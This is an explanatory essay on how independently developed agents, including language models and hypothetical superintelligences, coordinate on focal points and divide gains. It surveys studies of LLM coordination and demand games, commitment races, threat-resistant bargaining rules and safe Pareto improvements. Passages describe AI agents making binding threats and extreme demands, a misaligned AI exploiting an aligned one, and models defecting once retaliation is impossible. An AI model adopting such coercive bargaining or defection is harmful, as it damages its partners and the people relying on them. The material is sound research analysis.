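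Other-play also has the same limits. Hu and colleagues assumed that the algorithm receives a list of the game's symmetries, and they did not claim that other-play solves every coordination problem. If A values every unit equally while B has diminishing returns, the players are no longer interchangeable, and if the game has no other symmetries, other-play reduces to ordinary self-play. Treutlein and colleagues showed in 2021 that other-play can also leave ties. If two buttons that everyone can tell apart are equally good, separately trained agents may choose different ones.

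Researchers often test these methods by pairing agents that the same program trained from different random starting points. *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* (2026) examines whether the methods are also robust to differences in implementation. Distant agents would differ much more, since they would share no training program.

### Agents with different ideas of fairness

Other-play was designed for partners with the same objective. In *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, Stastny and colleagues (2021) studied agents whose interests partly conflict. They found that agents trained under different ideas of fairness failed to cooperate with each other.

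For example, suppose two agents meet repeatedly and can choose an outcome that gives one agent 10 and the other 4, or one that gives each 6. One agent has learned to maximise the total and the other to equalise payoffs, and both have learned to punish partners who don't cooperate. Each treats the other's attempt to be fair as cheating and retaliates, so both may end up with less than they would get from either outcome.

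Stastny and colleagues found that agents cooperated more when they could adapt to more than one norm. But an agent that readily accepts its partner's idea of fairness is easier to exploit, so this flexibility could not prevent every failure to cooperate.

### Do language models notice the same things?

Unlike these agents, language models aren't usually trained for one particular game. In *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (2026), Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues tested more than 20 of them. The main comparison used versions of Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen and OpenAI's GPT-oss. The researchers used 28 multiple-choice questions that Bardsley and colleagues had put to people, 14 in Amsterdam and 14 in Nottingham. Players had to pick an answer they liked, guess a partner's answer, or coordinate with a partner. Each model answered each question 90 times, with the options in different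 orders.

The score is the chance that two randomly drawn answers match, multiplied by the number of options. Choosing at random scores about 1, and perfect agreement on a question with five options scores 5. These are the average scores when players were trying to coordinate:

| Questions and instructions | People | Llama models | Qwen models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam, no hint | 1.85 | 2.24 | 1.92 |
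| Amsterdam, answer as a local would | 1.85 | 2.59 | 2.80 |
| Nottingham, no hint | 2.18 | 2.50 | 2.14 |
| Nottingham, answer as a local would | 2.18 | 2.66 | 2.31 |
| Nottingham, choose the odd one out | 2.18 | 2.29 | 1.69 |

Each column pools models from one family. When Aharon and colleagues pooled families from different developers, the models coordinated less well than models from the same family did, and people clearly outperformed the mixed group on the Nottingham questions.

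The models did surprisingly badly on some questions. One question offered champagne, chocolate, money, a trophy or nothing as a prize. People trying to coordinate overwhelmingly chose money, so two of them would match about 87% of the time. The models most often chose chocolate and would match about 54% of the time. On another question, people favoured the year 2000, while many models chose 1979 because it was the only prime number on the list.

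Models can score about as well as people without matching people's choices. Given Colorado, Florida, Louisiana, Nevada and Ontario, people mostly chose Florida, while the models tended to choose whichever option came first, although the order was random. When given a hint to choose the odd one out, the models almost always chose Ontario, the only option outside the United States, and scored 2.86, compared with 2.88 for people.

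Aharon and colleagues also mixed answers from people with answers from GPT-oss-120B. The coordination score was 0.54 lower than for people alone in Amsterdam and 0.87 lower in Nottingham. The basic instructions had described the partner as another language model, so the model had no particular reason to imitate people. But when the instructions described the partner as a person from Nottingham, the score there was still 0.49 lower than for people alone. Some pairs in the mixed sample contain two human answers or two model answers, so a person and the model would match even less often than these scores suggest.

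More reasoning didn't help. At higher reasoning settings, GPT-oss-120B often wrote a long justification and then chose the first option on the shuffled list. Other times it found a clue that was too obscure, such as the year Nottingham Forest won the football league. An agent that thinks longer can find more possible focal points, but this helps only if it also gets better at judging which one its partner will use.

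### Dividing discs with a person

Aharon and colleagues also used a version of the bargaining table, in which each player assigns every disc on a board to themselves or to the other player. If the two assignments for a disc agree, the chosen player gets its value. If they disagree, both players lose 20% of that value. The researchers paired GPT-oss with recorded choices that Dor Mizrahi and colleagues collected from 93 students.

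Across ten boards, two players who each claimed everything would lose 20.8 apiece, which implies that the discs were worth 104 in total. From this and the reported payoffs, we can work out how much of that value the players assigned the same way. The last three rows average the results for the two sides of the board:

| Who played | Total earned by both | Share of value assigned the same way |
|---|---|---|
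| Two people | 51.5 | 64% |
| GPT-oss and a person | 61.1 | 71% |
| A rule that gives each disc to the nearer player, and a person | 70.7 | 77% |
| A rule that claims every disc, and a person | 28.0 | 48% |

GPT-oss and the person split the total almost equally, with about 51% going to the model and 49% to the person. The model coordinated with people better than people did with each other, but the simple rule of following distance did better still. Results were worse with the smaller model, GPT-oss-20B, where the two players earned only 47.3 between them.

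We can't tell from these results whether the model was aiming for equality. On one board, giving each disc to the nearer player produces a 6/6 split, so a model that assigned discs only by distance would also split them equally. The results also don't show how two different models would divide the discs, because one player was always a person.

### What do models claim in a demand game?

Two studies include demand games between models. One of them, *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026), tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 games, including the demand game with 100 tokens. When models played each other, their average claims mostly fell between 32% and 51% of the total. Anthropic's models claimed 32% to 41% on average, while OpenAI's newest models claimed more.

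Averages in this range suggest that leaving tokens unclaimed may be a bigger problem than asking for too much. Two agents that both claim 32 leave 36 tokens unclaimed. But Affonso doesn't report how often the claims were compatible, and we can't work it out from the averages, because an agent that averages 45 might always claim 45 or might alternate between 30 and 60. The models also played repeated rounds and could see the earlier ones, so they could adjust to a partner, which distant traders can't do.

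The study has other weaknesses. Only 16 models, mostly cheaper ones, played each other, while the nine most advanced played against fixed strategies. The paper also gives inconsistent trial counts, 54,560 for the 16 models alone but 51,906 for the whole study.

Still, the results suggest that agreeing on terms and keeping to them are separate problems for language models. The models made fairly similar claims in the demand game, but their cooperation rates in games such as the prisoner's dilemma ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. A model's cooperation rate didn't predict how much it claimed. The last round is the most like a distant trade, because the partner can no longer retaliate. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57% of the time in that round, while Gemini 3 Pro's rate fell from 54% in the previous round to zero.

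Cooperation also changed greatly between versions. It fell from 50% in GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% in GPT-5 Nano, and rose from 8% in Gemini 2.0 Flash to 57% in Gemini 3 Flash. A model's behaviour may therefore be a poor guide to how its successor will behave.

In *Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction*, Potter, Eisape and colleagues (2026) had pairs of models divide a dollar over five rounds. They tested all 276 possible pairings of 23 models, including each model with a copy of itself. After each round, both models saw the other's claim and reasoning. The researchers also gave the models the same texts and scored how similar each pair's internal patterns of activity were, from 0 to 1.

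Pairs of more similar models earned more. Going from a similarity of 0 to 1 was associated with an estimated 14% to 30% increase in earnings, depending on the texts used for the comparison. The association remained after Potter and colleagues controlled for the difference between the two claims, so it wasn't simply due to similar models making similar claims. Matching claims don't guarantee earnings, since two claims of 70 earn nothing. The association also remained after they controlled for whether the models were identical, came from the same family or differed in size. But the study is correlational, and the researchers couldn't directly measure how much training data two models shared.

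An equal split can result from a failure to cooperate. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) includes a repeated game in which two agents claim items without exchanging messages. If their claims exceed the supply, they receive items in proportion to what they claimed. Suppose there are ten hats and ten books. Alice values each hat at 16 and each book at 4, while Bob's values are the reverse. If both claim everything, they split every item equally and get 100 each. If each claims only the items they value more, they get 160 each. But if Bob claims only the books and Alice claims everything, she gets 180 and he gets 80. This is a prisoner's dilemma much like the two-region trade, and the agents split everything equally when neither cooperates.

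### Agreement from a common source

Language models learn from overlapping collections of human writing, which include many examples of people sharing things equally and probably many discussions of the demand game. A model might claim half because it has learned that people do. If two models agree for that reason, they did not arrive at the equal split independently. Developers may also train their models to be fair, which would be another human influence on the result.

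Like Schelling's questions, these tests can't separate the appeal of symmetry from human habit. This matters less if the partner is another system trained on human text, since their shared source is a reason to expect agreement. For agents of independent origin, the failures are again more informative than the successes, since even models that had read so much human writing disagreed with people about which prize was the obvious one.

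Agents that learn without human text avoid part of this problem. But designers who give other-play a list of symmetries have already decided which differences the agents should ignore. A better test would train two groups without human text or a supplied list of symmetries, give them different tasks and rewards, and then have them divide something together for the first time.

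## What if one side commits to demanding more than half?

So far, A and B have each looked for terms the other would also choose. A could instead commit to claiming 70, which means refusing to revise the claim whatever it learns about B. If B foresees this, it can get 30 by giving in or nothing by holding out for half. The usual example is the game of Chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver wins by throwing the steering wheel out of the window where the other can see it.

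### Why would an agent hurry to commit?

Suppose a share p of A's possible partners would foresee a claim of 70 and back down to 30, while the rest insist on 50 whatever A does. All of them would claim 50 if A did. Claiming 50 therefore gets A 50 for certain, and claiming 70 gets it 70p on average. The larger claim is better if p is above 5/7, or about 71%.

B can treat A in the same way. Suppose each agent can fix a claim of 70, fix a claim of 50, or adjust, which means claiming whatever a committed partner leaves and 50 otherwise. The table shows what each policy earns:

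| Policy | Partner fixed on 70 | Partner fixed on 50 | Partner who adjusts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fix a claim of 70 | 0 | 0 | 70 |
| Fix a claim of 50 | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| Adjust | 30 | 50 | 50 |

Adjusting never earns less than insisting on half, and it earns more against a partner fixed on 70. But agents have a reason to fix a claim of 70 only because some partners adjust. If nobody insisted on half, and agents switched between adjusting and fixing 70 according to which earned more, 40% of them would end up fixing 70. Everyone would then average 42, and 16% of meetings would leave both sides with nothing. If more than two-sevenths of agents insist on half, fixing 70 earns less than adjusting, but each agent who insists would do at least as well by adjusting instead.

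In *The Commitment Races problem*, Kokotajlo (2019) called this kind of contest a commitment race. He worried about agents that choose purely by expected consequences and ignore how their options came about. He called them both bullies and cowards because they make threats they expect to work and give in to threats when resisting would leave them worse off.

In this race, A commits first if it fixes its claim before working out what B will do, and B works out A's claim before fixing its own. Each agent learns about the other through its own reasoning, so the order doesn't depend on which agent acts earlier in time. A could commit first even if it lived a billion years after B, as long as B had predicted A's claim and adapted to it.

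This gives agents a reason to think less. By studying bargaining for longer, A might find better terms or notice a mistake. But if it also learns that B has committed to demanding 70, it will settle for 30 if it cares only about consequences. Kokotajlo points out that the agents would do better as a group if they all learned more before committing, but each one gains by committing early, when it knows little.

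The worst outcomes occur when two agents commit without knowing about each other, and this can happen even if neither is greedy. Kokotajlo imagines two AI systems that each resolve to punish bullying. One considers any demand above Nash's solution bullying, while the other uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, so when they meet they are locked into a war. In the earlier example where only B had diminishing returns, A's claim under Nash's solution and B's under the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution add up to about 105 units, but only 100 are available.

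Kokotajlo wasn't certain that commitment races are a big problem, but he thought they would matter more if acausal trade is real. Distant partners would model an agent's reasoning directly, so the agent couldn't bluff.

A's commitment helps A only if B predicts it, so B could protect itself by refusing to find out what A will claim. B would then have to rely on general expectations about agents like A. This deters A from committing only if A expects B to refuse. Otherwise A may still commit to claiming 70, and the two claims will be incompatible. Refusing would also leave B with less evidence about whether A will deliver its side of a trade.

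### Refusing just often enough

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky has argued that agents get caught in commitment races only if they respond foolishly to commitments. His remedy is the flexible policy that Becky could use in the ultimatum game. If half is fair, B accepts a demand for D units with a probability just under 50/D, so A expects just under 50 however much more than half it demands:

| A demands | B accepts just under | B's share if it accepts | B's average | Units wasted on average |
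|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 83% | 40 | 33.3 | 16.7 |
| 70 | 71% | 30 | 21.4 | 28.6 |
| 80 | 63% | 20 | 12.5 | 37.5 |
| 90 | 56% | 10 | 5.6 | 44.4 |

For a demand of 70, the probability is again 5/7. A gets the same average payoff from a single partner who accepts just under 71% of the time as from a group in which just under 71% would back down. By randomising, B alone can make demanding 70 worse for A than an equal split, just as a large enough minority of stubborn agents would.

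With this protection, B averages 21.4 units when A demands 70. That is less than the 30 it would get by always accepting, but much more than it would get by refusing every unequal offer. B also doesn't need to know whether A is a bully or sincerely believes that 70 is fair, because the same probability removes A's gain in both cases.

In the two-region trade, each agent has 10 without a deal, so B has to consider A's gain over 10. A gains 4.1 from an equal split and 6.7 from a 70/30 split in its favour. B should therefore accept 70/30 just under 61.5% of the time, so that A gains slightly less on average by demanding it than by splitting equally. When A does demand 70/30, B then gains about 0.6 on average, compared with 0.95 if it always accepted and 4.1 from an equal split.

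If a clash is very damaging, B needs to refuse only rarely to make A's demand worse for A than a fair arrangement. Suppose that A gets 5 from winning a game of Chicken and 2 from a fair arrangement, and that each driver loses 100 in a crash. If B swerves 97% of the time, A averages 1.85 by driving straight, which is less than the 2 it would get from the fair arrangement. But if B loses 1 by swerving, the occasional crashes raise B's average loss from 1 to about 4.

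B also has to be willing to refuse when the time comes. In 1984 the philosopher Derek Parfit imagined two men on an island, one of whom always carries out his threats. He enslaves the other by threatening to blow them both up. The second man ends his slavery by turning himself into someone who always ignores threats. Later the first man forgets about this change and threatens to blow up the island unless he gets a coconut. The second man refuses, and they both die. Parfit thought it had been rational to acquire this disposition but irrational to act on it. B faces a milder version of the same problem whenever it refuses, because 30 units are better than none once A has fixed its claim.

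### Accepting less than a fair deal

In *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*, Yudkowsky (2013) had earlier suggested a compromise that doesn't depend on chance. In his example, two agents that can read each other's code play four rounds of a prisoner's dilemma. Each gets 12 points if both always cooperate and 8 if both always defect. One agent offers to cooperate in three rounds if the other cooperates in all four, which would give the first agent 14 points and the second 9. The second agent would get one more point by accepting than if both always defected. Yudkowsky thinks it should refuse, because otherwise every agent that can read its code will offer it the same bad deal.

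Suppose the first agent sincerely believes that 13 for itself and 11 for its partner would be fair. If the partner gave in, it would reward agents for adopting ideas of fairness that suit them. But the partner could safely agree to 11 for the first agent and 10 for itself, because the first agent would then get less than the 12 it could have had from an equal split, and so would gain nothing from its idea of fairness. Yudkowsky's rule is to accept less than your fair share only if the other agent also gets less than you think is fair.

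To apply the rule, each agent lists its fallbacks, which might start with 100 for each, then 98 for itself and 99 for the other, then 96 and 98. Each step down leaves the other agent with less, so nobody gains by pushing for more. Yudkowsky concluded that all agents would then have a reason to be fair and "obey the Galactic Schelling Point". He didn't say where that point is. Since utilities have no common unit, he assumed that the agents had a "magical" definition of a fair outcome and asked how they should use it.

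The size of the steps matters. Suppose A thinks that a 50/50 split of 100 units is fair, while B thinks that B should get 60 and A 40. In the demand game, their claims would total 110 and both would get nothing. Suppose each agent instead lets the other have what it considers the other's fair share, minus a penalty for every unit by which it falls short of its own:

| Penalty per unit of shortfall | A gets | B gets | Units wasted |
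|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 50 | 10 |
| 0.1 units | 38.9 | 48.9 | 12.2 |
| 0.5 units | 30 | 40 | 30 |

Armstrong suggested the version without a penalty in a reply to Yudkowsky. That version wastes the least, but B gets 50 whatever it considers fair, so it has no reason to moderate its views. With a penalty of 0.1, B loses 1.1 units by insisting on 60, while A loses 11.1. A harsher penalty gives B a stronger reason to accept half, but it also makes both sides lose more when they honestly disagree.

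*Cooperative Oracles* (2017) turned Yudkowsky's idea into a formal procedure called nonexploited bargaining. Each agent has a "fair set" of all the outcomes in which it doesn't feel exploited. The procedure takes the outcomes in every agent's fair set and chooses one that is efficient among them.

An agent's fair set must meet two conditions. Whatever the others do, the agent must have some response that keeps it from being exploited, and its acceptable responses must vary smoothly enough as the others' behaviour changes. If every agent's fair set meets both conditions, a fixed-point theorem guarantees that the sets overlap.

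For example, suppose two agents face a prisoner's dilemma in which mutual cooperation is worth 1 to each. Each thinks that it deserves 1.1 and the other deserves 0.8, and lowers that 0.8 by 0.1 for every unit its own payoff falls short of 1.1. The best outcome that both consider fair gives each agent about 0.77. Both lose something by being greedy, but they keep most of the gains from cooperating.

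The procedure doesn't always settle the terms, though. Suppose one agent objects only if its partner gets more than it does, while the partner always cooperates and never objects to anything the first agent does in return. Any level of cooperation by the first agent is then acceptable and efficient, and the procedure picks one arbitrarily. Distant agents couldn't rely on making the same arbitrary choice. They would also have to work out each other's fair sets and both decide to use the procedure.

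### Will the other agent take any notice?

In *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, DiGiovanni (2023) examines the policy of demanding a fair share and rejecting unfair demands in proportion to how unfair they are. He assumes for the sake of argument that all agents who want a fair deal would agree on what is fair. Even then, he thinks the policy solves the problem only if nearly all capable agents adopt it or if the other agent chooses its own policy in response to yours, and he finds neither assumption plausible.

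If agents must commit before they can communicate, nearly all of them would commit to fairness only if they reasoned so much alike that one agent's decision to be fair settled what the others decide. DiGiovanni points out that agents can share a decision theory without sharing a whole decision procedure. Two agents could both follow evidential decision theory, for example, but describe the bargaining problem differently, notice different evidence about each other, or use different shortcuts when the full calculation is too long.

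The best way to bargain depends on the other bargainers, so even capable agents may not converge on a single procedure. Convergence is more reasonable to expect in arithmetic, where the right answer doesn't depend on who else is calculating. In the example with a share p of partners who back down, an agent whose past partners backed down 80% of the time would learn to claim 70, and one whose partners backed down 60% of the time would learn to claim 50. Agents may also have to make important bargains before they are capable enough to converge.

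The other possibility is that A responds to B's policy. If A predicts that B will accept a demand for 70 slightly less than five times in seven, A has no reason to make that demand. But B doesn't adapt to A's demands, because adapting would make it exploitable, and A can follow the same reasoning and fix its demand without considering B's policy. In that case B's refusals don't deter A, and B loses 8.6 units on average by refusing. DiGiovanni claims only that B can't be confident A won't behave like this.

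He has a different objection to the lists of fallbacks. Suppose Clippy, a misaligned AI, is sure that Friendly, an aligned one, will back down rather than fight. If both agree to use the lists, a disagreement becomes less damaging, so Friendly may demand more than it would without them. Clippy foresees this and refuses to take part. Friendly could promise not to raise its demand, but Clippy would then have to verify what Friendly would have done if Clippy had refused.

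### Updateless agents and blind demands

Two updateless agents are still in a game of Chicken, even though neither has to commit in a hurry. An updateless agent can always do later what a wiser version of its past self would have committed to. DiGiovanni accepts that this could prevent some foolish commitments, such as insisting on one fairness rule because the agent had never considered another. But an updateless agent still avoids acting on information that would weaken its bargaining position, including the other agent's demand, so two such agents choose their demands without regard to each other.

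For example, suppose each side thinks there is a 75% chance that the other will claim 30 and a 25% chance that it will claim 50. Claiming 70 is then worth 52.5 on average and claiming 50 is worth 50, so both claim 70 and get nothing. Each side was badly wrong about the other and had deliberately ignored the information that would have corrected the mistake.

DiGiovanni argues that risking conflict may be a good bet beforehand, even though conflict always looks foolish afterwards because both sides could have done better by agreeing. An agent might take that bet because it is overconfident that others will yield, or because it cares much more about winning than about the damage from conflict.

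The agents could try to choose their policies from an even more general starting point, before either knows which agent it is or what it wants. They would then need to agree on that starting point and on what to believe there. Suppose five sets of beliefs seemed equally natural and one led to slightly better terms for A. A could commit to that set, and the race to commit first would begin again over the choice of beliefs.

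DiGiovanni still doesn't expect extreme demands to be the norm. Fair demands are symmetric in some sense, so a wider range of agents will accept them, which makes them less risky. He adds that evolution tends to favor agents that prefer symmetric ideas of fairness. But possible minds vary enormously, and he thinks we can't be confident that AI systems with different values would consider the risk of conflict too high to justify extreme demands.

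DiGiovanni isn't especially excited about the search for more attractive symmetric solutions, because a better focal point doesn't help with an agent that has a motive to reject every symmetric deal. One such solution is the ROSE value, which the pseudonymous writer Diffractor introduced in 2022. It resists threats, which would be useful in cases like Treutlein's game, where strategic threats reduced one player's payoff from 4 to 2.5. But any new solution also has to stand out to agents more than Nash's and the others do.

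### Making a clash less costly

Another approach limits the damage when demands conflict, without changing the demands themselves. A safe Pareto improvement is a change in how agents bargain that leaves each of them at least as well off, however they would otherwise have bargained. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements* traces the idea to unpublished work by Oesterheld in 2016.

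*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) gives the example of two parties who would otherwise go to war over territory. They could instead hold a lottery in which each side's chance of getting the territory equals its chance of winning the war. Both would avoid the harm of fighting without having to agree on what division is fair.

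Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, construct a safe Pareto improvement for a version of Chicken. Each player gets 3 if both swerve and −9 if both dare. If only one dares, that player gets 5 and the other gets 1. Player 2 also has an option it would never normally choose, which gives player 1 a payoff of 8 and player 2 nothing.

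Before playing, the two agree that each will write "dare" or "swerve" on a piece of paper, and that what they have written will determine their actions and any payments between them. By using the extra option, they can turn every payoff v into 0.5v + 2.5:

| What the players choose | Original payoffs | New payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9 and −9 | −2 and −2 |
| Only one dares | 5 and 1 | 5 and 3 |
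| Both swerve | 3 and 3 | 4 and 4 |

Rescaling a player's utility doesn't change which gambles that player prefers, so Sauerberg and Oesterheld assume the players would behave the same way in both games. If each player dares with a probability of 1/6 in both games, their average payoff rises from 2.7 to 3.8. A player who expects to win by daring has no reason to object either.

This method doesn't work for the demand game if each unit is always worth the same to both players. The 70/30 and 50/50 divisions are already efficient, so a safe improvement can't change their payoffs. A rescaling that leaves payoffs of 70 and 50 unchanged leaves all other payoffs unchanged, so the players still get nothing if they clash. Sauerberg and Oesterheld get around this by having the players sell an outsider the right to whatever a clash would have wasted. Distant agents have no such outsider, and they can't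 sign a joint agreement before they play.

DiGiovanni and colleagues' method requires programs that can read each other's code, but no such agreement. Each program checks whether the two usual demands would lead to an inefficient outcome. If so, it proposes a fallback, which it uses only if the other program proposes the same one. In their Scheduling Game, two AI assistants choose one of three slots for a meeting. Slot 1 is worth 3 to one side and 1 to the other, slot 2 is worth the reverse, and slot 3 is worth 1 to each. If each insists on its favourite, there is no meeting and both get nothing, but with the fallback they meet in slot 3.

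The programs must still propose the same fallback, which is a smaller version of the coordination problem. DiGiovanni and colleagues found a partial solution. If the players are confident that nobody will punish them for being willing to renegotiate, and some other assumptions about their beliefs hold, each should be willing to fall back at least to the point where every player gets the lowest payoff it could get in any efficient outcome. In the Scheduling Game this is slot 3, which gives each side 1. A side would also get 1 by accepting the other's favourite slot, so this fallback doesn't reward it for insisting on its own.

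How much this guarantees depends on the game. If players in the demand game can claim only between 30 and 70, each is guaranteed at least 30. If they can claim anything from 0 to 100, a player's worst efficient outcome is nothing, so the guarantee is worthless. It is also worthless in the two-region trade, because each agent's worst efficient outcome is worse than keeping its own region. The guarantee is more valuable when a clash destroys something, as a war does, than when a clash only prevents a trade.

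Players may be able to go beyond the minimum if they can agree on a better improvement, but agreeing can be difficult. Sauerberg and Oesterheld tested several methods on randomly generated games and found that allowing payments made safe Pareto improvements more common but also tended to make the players disagree more about which one to use.

DiGiovanni (2026) warns in *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* that AI systems or the people involved might lock in commitments that rule out safe Pareto improvements or remove other parties' incentives to accept them. For example, an agent that expects a clash to do little harm may demand more, which gives its partner the same reason to opt out that Clippy had.

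### Committing before looking

*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) argues that artificial superintelligences (ASIs) wouldn't need to rush to commit. A has to fix its claim before it models B's commitment, but it can first think about bargaining in general for as long as it likes. If both agents do this, neither can adapt to the other's claim, and according to the essay, careful agents would probably make claims that are nearly compatible.

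The proposal includes a rule for small overlaps. Suppose each agent claims 51 of the 100 units, leaving 49 for the other. Each destroys anything the other takes above 49, plus half a unit for every unit by which its own share falls short of 51. Both get 47, so an overlap of two units wastes six. This is Yudkowsky's scheme with a penalty of 0.5. The losses grow quickly with the overlap. Two agents that each claim 60 get only 20 each, and two that each claim 67 get nothing.

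The day after publishing the essay, its author put the chance that the proposal works at 75%, and three days later reported a potentially fatal flaw. The flaw is that B could add an exception to its policy and yield to any agent that fixed a large demand without foreseeing the exception. B does better by yielding whenever it meets such an agent, and the exception can't encourage anyone to make large demands, because an agent that foresaw it wouldn't qualify. But if many agents adopt this exception, those who blindly fix large demands will do best, and the race may start again.

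A commenter replied that B should respond to the earlier decision to fix the demand. If most unbreakable demands exist because agents hoped to gain from them, refusing them makes fixing a demand less profitable, so fewer agents will do it. For this to work between distant strangers, an agent must consider B's likely refusal before fixing its demand, even if it is too simple to model B in detail. The essay's author came to think this might be possible if B's decision rests on simpler reasoning that such an agent can imagine. An agent that can't do even that will demand 70 whatever B's policy is, leaving B to choose between 30 units and nothing.
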